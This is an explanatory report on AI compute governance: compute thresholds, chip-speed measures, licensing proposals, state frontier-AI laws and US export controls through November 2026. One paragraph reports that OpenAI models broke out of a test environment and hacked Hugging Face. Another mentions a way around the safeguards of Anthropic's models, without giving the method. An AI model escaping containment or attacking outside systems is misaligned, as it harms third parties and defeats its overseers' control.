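# Who may authorise large-scale computing for AI: competing claims, unauthorised use and rival authorities

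## What there is to authorise: chips, data centres, training runs and access

Compute is the computing power that companies, universities and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips that supply it. A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. A developer trains it by passing text, images and other data through the network and correcting those numbers a little at a time. The continuous computation that produces the model is called a training run, and using the finished model, such as to answer a question, is called inference. A training run for the most capable models, called frontier models, occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations own that many. National governments, the states whose technology is in the chips, the states where the data centres stand, and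 the owners all claim a say over who may use the chips and for what, as would international bodies that so far exist only as proposals.

AI developers want more chips because researchers have found that, in many areas of AI, a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as more computation is spent on it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, the computation used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Developers seldom publish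 such figures, and at that rate of growth larger runs have very probably taken place since.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these with compute as points of control. They rated compute the easiest to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because very few firms make it. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which such controls would affect, and Heim and colleagues themselves say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

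Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips drew more than 25 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The biggest sites now draw about forty times as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle in Indiana first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has no powers of inspection and works from satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment. About four in five of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its database covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI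 compute in September 2026, so the largest sites are much easier to find than the rest. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are being used for, so an authority needs the operator's records to find out.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's job also cannot run another's at the same time. Data and algorithms have neither feature, since anyone who has downloaded a published paper or dataset can copy it at almost no cost.

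Hardware is easier to quantify than training runs. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but it is harder to establish how much computation went into a particular model. Sastry and colleagues conceded that methods of measuring this were not fully standardised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the existing rules lack any independent technical means of checking the amounts developers report.

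Sastry and colleagues found that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, that TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Two years later Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wrote that a small number of factories still produced virtually all high-end AI chips. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China has a separate supply from Huawei's Ascend chips, though Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

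All these advantages weaken as the number of chips falls. Barnett observes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it, so control is far more practical before a model exists than after. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The estimates he cites put this reduction at between 3 and 60 times a year, too wide a range to say with confidence how long a fixed limit would stay useful. Some powerful specialised systems take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations. Newer methods let developers spread one training run over several sites, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this does not reduce the number of chips they need.

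None of this determines who should govern. Sastry and colleagues use "policymakers" to mean "(ideally legitimate) authorities" of any sort, including company executives and international coalitions. The features that let a democratic regulator restrain a reckless developer would serve an authoritarian government equally well, a danger Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four objects of permission

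An authority can control who may buy, import or hold chips, for example through export licences. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the United States Department of Commerce, decides case by case whether certain chips below a set speed may go to users in China and Macau.

An authority can also control the assembly of chips into a cluster, a set of chips that works as a single system. Chips joined by fast links can do work that the same chips could not readily do if they were scattered across separate offices. A cluster differs from a data centre, which is a place. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. The operator may also divide the chips in a data centre among many customers. Under the scheme Barnett describes, states would bring every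 cluster above a certain size into a monitored data centre.

A training run is one use of chips, and the same cluster can train a weather model one month, answer chatbot queries the next and train a frontier model after that without any chip changing hands. Barnett's scheme would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and leave people free to use existing models. To enforce such a rule, an authority has to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

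Lastly, an authority can control access. Users of AI chips more often rent them than own them, usually from a compute provider, which is a company that owns or runs data centres and rents out their capacity. The provider's customers have remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology itself. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle data centre and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as its user. A rule that covered only possession would leave a gap, because a company barred from buying chips might still rent them. A United States rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses that gap for companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues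 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Permission for one of these things does not cover the others. A company may lawfully own chips and connect them into a cluster, but still need permission to carry out a particular training run or to give a particular customer access.

### Measuring work and measuring speed

Rules on compute use two kinds of measure, the size of a training run and the speed of hardware. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The size of a training run is the total FLOP its chips perform, while hardware speed is measured in operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, the speed of the chips is the car's speed.

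The United States export rules express the speed of a chip as its total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware gives the formula as the chip's listed speed multiplied by the length of the operation, which in full is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles because chips can calculate at several levels of precision. An 8-bit number holds fewer digits than a 16-bit number, and a typical AI chip handles about twice as many of them per second, so multiplying by the length gives about the same result for both. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Epoch AI's page *Largest AI Data Center* uses the 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is also about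 15,800. Both speeds assume that the chip carries out every operation. Manufacturers often advertise double the figure by assuming that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data, but TPP excludes that gain.

The result is also consistent with the export-control rules in use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, states that the H100 exceeds the threshold by almost ten times. That fits the figure of 1,600 for total processing performance (TPP) that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses in its guide to the 2023 rules.

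| Measure | What it counts | Value for Nvidia's H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | Speed at a stated precision | About 989 trillion at 16 bits |
| TPP | Speed adjusted for precision | About 15,800 |
| Aggregate TPP | The TPP of many chips added together | About 15.8 million for 1,000 chips |
| Total FLOP | Work done over a period | About 8.5 × 10¹⁹ for one chip in a day at full speed |

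President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for both total operations and computing speed. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and compute providers had to report clusters with high-speed networking that were faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at 16 bits. At full speed they would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or twelve days, and a run the size of Grok 4's in about 58 days. Real clusters work below their listed speed, so an actual run would take longer. A limit on hardware therefore caps how much computing a cluster's users could do in a given time, while a limit on total operations applies to the computing they have done or plan to do.

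The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s by July. A customer running 760 H100s at full speed for a year would perform roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

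### Permission, power and right

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty begins. The duty may be notification, which means telling an authority, or authorisation, which means getting its permission first. Under Biden's order, a developer that reported a large training run could carry on with it, whereas an exporter that needs a licence cannot ship its chips until it receives one.

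Authority can mean power, legal right or legitimacy. A data-centre operator has the power to disconnect a customer within minutes, but it may have no legal right to do so if its contract forbids disconnection while the customer pays. Even if the law lets the operator turn away anyone it likes, people may deny that a private company should decide which countries' scientists can train large models. They are then disputing its legitimacy. A body has de facto authority if those it commands generally obey, whether or not it has the right to command them. It has legitimate authority if it has the right to decide the matter, so that they have reason to comply beyond fear of a penalty.

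Unauthorised use is use of compute without a permission that a particular authority requires, so the description is incomplete unless it names that authority. A hacker who trains a model on stolen data-centre capacity is a simple case, because the hacker breaks a rule and claims no right to authorise the use. Sastry and colleagues expect operators to expel such intruders easily once they detect them. If a Chinese company rents several thousand chips in Malaysia with the Malaysian government's approval but without the required American licence, the use is unauthorised under American law but authorised under Malaysian law. Malaysia is a rival authority if it claims its own right to permit the use and can make its permission effective. In that case, calling the company a mere rule-breaker would assume that the American claim prevails.

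### The five claimants

The claims can overlap at a single site, such as Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as its owner and OpenAI as its user, and projects capacity equal to about 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028.

A national government may claim the right to license the largest training runs because they endanger its public, as governments license other hazardous activities. The United States could make that claim as the user state, where the company using the compute has its headquarters. It has a separate claim as the supplier state because the chips contain its technology, and that claim would hold even if the company were French or Japanese. The Emirates are the host state, because the buildings stand on their land and rely on their grid and courts. G42 and OpenAI can appeal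 to property and contract, as can other owners, cloud companies and developers. The remaining claimant is an international authority, which would act for people in all the countries that a dangerous model might affect, most of which have no chips, data centres or developers of their own.

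## The case for national governments as licensors

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a public authority's permission before starting a very large training run. Supporters argue that training at the largest scale can give a model abilities its developer did not predict, and that some of these could harm people who never agreed to the risk and have no contract with the developer to protect them. Suing afterwards would not help these people much, because the harms that supporters fear most would cost more than any company could pay.

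A statute can bind every developer in a country, including those that have made no voluntary commitment. Announcing a plan for federal legislation, Representative Sara Jacobs of California said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for the United Kingdom by the campaign group ControlAI, cites warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that advanced AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI objects that British developers' safety commitments are still voluntary despite these warnings.

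Supporters can also point to a case in which AI models harmed an outside company. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Some of the models were unreleased, so a law that applied only after release would not yet have covered them.

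All this supports public regulation more directly than licensing. A government could instead require audits, make developers liable for damage or stop a dangerous model once someone discovers the danger. Licensing improves on those measures only if officials can learn enough before or during a training run to know whether to forbid it. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wrote in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023) that the abilities of the largest models are difficult to predict. This is a reason for caution, but it also makes it doubtful that an official could tell a dangerous run from a harmless one by reading an application. A licence would therefore have to work mainly through its conditions, such as tests during training and a reliable way to stop the run.

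### How a licence would work

ControlAI proposes to turn the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. The plans would have to match the commitments that leading companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, so commitments that companies can now drop would become conditions of training.

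Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their hardware exceeded 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their chips and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. About 100 H100s reach this threshold at 16-bit precision, and they would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for clusters a thousand times higher. Such a low threshold would help the regulator notice a developer that spread a run over many small providers, but it would also cover universities and small cloud companies that could not train a frontier model by themselves.

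The remaining licence covers applications built on an approved model. It is meant to catch modifications that add to the model's abilities, and approval would be automatic for applications that do not add significantly to them.

An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. ControlAI would also ban some systems, including any that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks and any that improved other AI systems. The bans would apply even below the compute thresholds, regardless of the developer's safety plan. The proposal includes no deadline for the regulator's decisions and no right of appeal, both of which would matter to an applicant. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a review lasting months would take far longer than the run.

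Whittlestone and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Cambridge research centre and OpenAI, recommended a more gradual approach. The government would begin with a voluntary pilot in which companies reported their largest runs. It could then make reporting compulsory above an unspecified "very high" threshold, and possibly require licences later. Compute providers would check the few customers who bought very large amounts, for instance against blacklists. Researchers who wanted a large share of publicly funded compute would have to show that they used it responsibly or accept outside review. The government could impose this condition without a new licensing law because it would be allocating its own chips.

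Starting with a reporting requirement would let officials learn how developers conduct large runs before deciding what a licence should require. But an authority entitled only to information cannot stop a run it learns about. The United Kingdom has enacted neither proposal.

### What the law requires now

Several governments already use compute thresholds to trigger duties to publish, test and report, but not a duty to ask permission. The table covers the main laws as of early December 2026.

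| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty | Permission needed before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California: SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
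| New York: RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Much the same as California's | Similar duties, plus independent audits of large developers | Civil penalties, enforced much as in the other two states | No |
| China: generative AI measures of 2023 | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion; no compute threshold | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Warnings, suspension of the service and fines under related laws | No, but review comes before public release |

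No other country appears to license training runs, though this is hard to confirm for every jurisdiction. China's system comes closest, but it controls public release and exempts developers who offer nothing to the public. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer does not need its approval to begin training. Biden's order, since revoked, required only reports.

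The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) calls the approach of California's AI safety law "very light-touch" because the law sets no standard for the safety measures themselves. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks, so it can satisfy the law by publishing a weak plan and following it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must review their plans every year and describe how they protect the files of unreleased models.

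According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, but Illinois also requires outside audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* cautions that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government would at first have to do the checking itself.

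The California and New York laws place no duties on compute providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have covered developers, compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Neither law therefore has an equivalent to ControlAI's compute licence, and state officials have to rely on the company conducting a run for information about it.

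### Governing through older statutes

The United States government has also claimed authority over AI under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a complete system for licensing chips, training and release would almost certainly need new legislation, but existing statutes could provide parts of one.

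The Defense Production Act is a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden's order used it to require reports on training, security and safety tests, apparently under section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies. Officials had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of particular industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. Some Republicans and technology lobbyists questioned its legality. The Institute's memorandum calls their public arguments legally dubious but acknowledges a real concern about executive overreach.

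Other parts of the Act could go further. The president can allocate materials and facilities, and could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing conditions. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic the government used a related power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, but did not use it to restrict an industry. The Act also protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved, which could include one to limit the growth of training runs. Congress must renew these powers periodically. Its 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so using them now depends on a later extension.

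Export law gave the government a much more immediate power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive or use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown says an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. The method gave users access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

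A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's own staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

Mayer Brown identifies two new legal claims in the first letter. The Commerce Department treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's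 statutory authority.

The letter required authorisation only for access to finished models, so Anthropic could continue to train new ones. Anthropic withdrew its best products on the day it received the order, despite the order's doubtful legality, which shows that the federal government has de facto authority over a leading developer. Supporters of licensing can take this as proof that a government can act quickly. It is equally good evidence for replacing such letters with a statute, since Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing before it lost its market. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer knows them in advance.

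### Bills in Congress and the Super Intelligence Force

Members of Congress have proposed powers to stop a dangerous model, but they differ on which officials should hold them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would receive incident reports and license independent organisations to verify developers' safety work. Developers would not need a licence to train models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill's emergency authority requires a risk that a single incident will cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

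Jacobs and her colleagues published the outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks, impose civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a similar threshold of harm. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend its development or use. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. A company would get a hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER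 Act. The most severe proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a 20-year prison sentence on anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

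President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, days after ordering federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that the force's charter requires it to plan for threats from AI while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development.

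The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and on how the government should respond. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The Force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is to set up a reporting system. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to use such a system. For now the Force can recommend a licensing system but cannot operate one.

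The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating investigations and lawsuits involving AI, advising on legislation and acting as the department's contact with the Force.

### Federal, state and local power

If the law should bind every developer, national legislation is a better fit than state legislation, because a model trained in Nevada can harm people in California. So far, however, only states have passed laws on frontier models. Companies may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere to avoid running separate systems, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that state laws could become a de facto national standard.

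The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department team to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws.

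Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Political and legal pressure can therefore change a state's law even when federal power to override it is uncertain.

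Congress can override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position in November, under which the federal government would oversee national and international risks and states would govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has drafted a similar statute, arguing that differing state rules for developers particularly burden start-ups and open-source projects.

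State and local officials also control land and electricity. A county can refuse planning permission for a data centre, and a utility can delay its connection to the grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, lets the grid operator order new sites that draw 75 MW or more to cut their use in an emergency. Stargate Abilene draws about eleven times that amount. In August 2026 Texas also paused grid approvals. These powers affect whether and when an owner can run a cluster, but they are a poor substitute for a training licence. Officials normally use them to protect the electricity supply and local residents, and once a site is connected, its owner may train any model there. The public pressure behind these powers is considerable. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

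### Do thresholds measure risk?

Every licensing proposal needs a rule about who must apply, and critics say that compute is a bad basis for it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), opponents of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold would in time capture routine work while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training. Barnett cites rates of efficiency gain from threefold to sixtyfold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the lowest rate and in about seven months at the highest.

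Computation spent on running a model causes a further problem, because developers can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question or by running many copies together, and neither adds to the size of the training run. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses part of this problem by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, in the count. It does not include ordinary use by customers.

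Defenders reply that a threshold only decides which developers must come forward, and that the authority can judge the danger by other means. The EU's AI Act works this way. The Commission can add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its abilities, a developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the number. An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used 10²⁴ FLOP for its "medium-concern" tier but placed models in a higher tier for dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, thought even the lower tier's threshold should have been higher. The FRONTIER Act gives a narrower power. According to its section-by-section summary, the under secretary can increase the thresholds, which would exempt routine work as computing became cheaper but would not bring in small, efficient models.

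Capability tests can correct a compute threshold only once a model exists. Before a training run starts, the planned amount of computation is one of the few relevant facts known, so a system of prior permission almost has to use it. Supporters of licensing therefore have to accept that some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead favours mandatory transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

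### Does licensing favour incumbents?

Getting a licence takes money and time, and large companies can spare both more easily than their challengers. They can also influence the rules. OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three states share, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that would apply to its own work. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a related complaint from Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA. He said that the cost of complying with inconsistent state laws falls hardest on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state.

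Whittlestone and colleagues answered the general objection by setting a very high threshold. They expected customer checks to affect only a handful of buyers and most AI research to continue unaffected. This reply is convincing for their proposal, since applying for a licence would be a small burden for any company that can afford a frontier training run. It doesn't work for ControlAI's version, which would require a licence for a data centre with about 100 H100s and for applications built on other companies' models.

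California protects smaller developers by reserving the fuller duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This fits poorly with the argument for licensing, because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. A new company with billions from investors but no revenue could train a model as large as OpenAI's and face only the lighter duties.

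## The case for the state whose technology is in the chips

A national licensing law binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction, but a company elsewhere can train a similar model on the same kind of chip. The United States claims authority over that company too, because it supplies the technology in the chips. It argues that a state may set conditions on the use of its technology anywhere in the world when that use threatens the state's security.

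The argument is that no state has to equip a rival's army, and a state that is free to refuse a sale is also free to attach conditions to it. Governments that export weapons often require the buyer to promise not to pass them on. A buyer who accepts American chips on similar conditions has agreed to them, and one who objects can look for another supplier.

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect in November, lists the uses the government fears. They include cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, "weaponized disinformation" and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A data centre's distance from the United States does not protect against any of these. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia can send the finished weights to Beijing over a network.

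Renting also gave Chinese companies a way around the limits on buying chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to companies in China. If the United States had a good reason to stop those companies from buying the chips, it also applies to renting, since a customer gets the same computation either way.

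### How a foreign-made chip comes under American law

A chip can go from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. American law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory made it with major equipment that is itself such a product. An AI chip must also be fast enough to appear on the control list. Almost every advanced chip meets the technology test, because designers use American design software and factories use American machines. The rule once applied only to certain destinations and customers. The Biden administration extended it to the whole world for advanced AI chips, and Morrison Foerster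 notes that the November rule keeps that worldwide scope.

The EAR continue to apply to the chip after its first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport". A change in its use or user within one foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". A Malaysian company that sells its chips to a Thai one may therefore need permission from the US government, although neither company is American.

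This gives the United States power over foreign factories as well as foreign buyers. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List of restricted foreign parties. Any factory making chips for them then needed an American licence before delivering, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

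### From the 2022 controls to the H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security first imposed broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The text did not specify whether a data centre that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company was acquiring them "for" that company. The November 2026 rule has reopened that question.

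The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system. It sorted countries into tiers and placed new controls on the weights of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted security conditions. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Exporters were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month it would not enforce the rule.

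The next major change loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China and Macau. Officials now decide each application on its merits if the sale meets several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
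- Production for China may not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The recipient must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- Each shipment must go through independent testing in the United States before export.

Later in 2026 the Commerce Department announced in guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations outside China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips that they could not import.

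### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

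A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. It therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company but not the Shanghai office of a German company. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these exports outright.

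The limit applies across "linked data centres", which share work over a network and function as one system, so an operator cannot stay below it simply by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that operators cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

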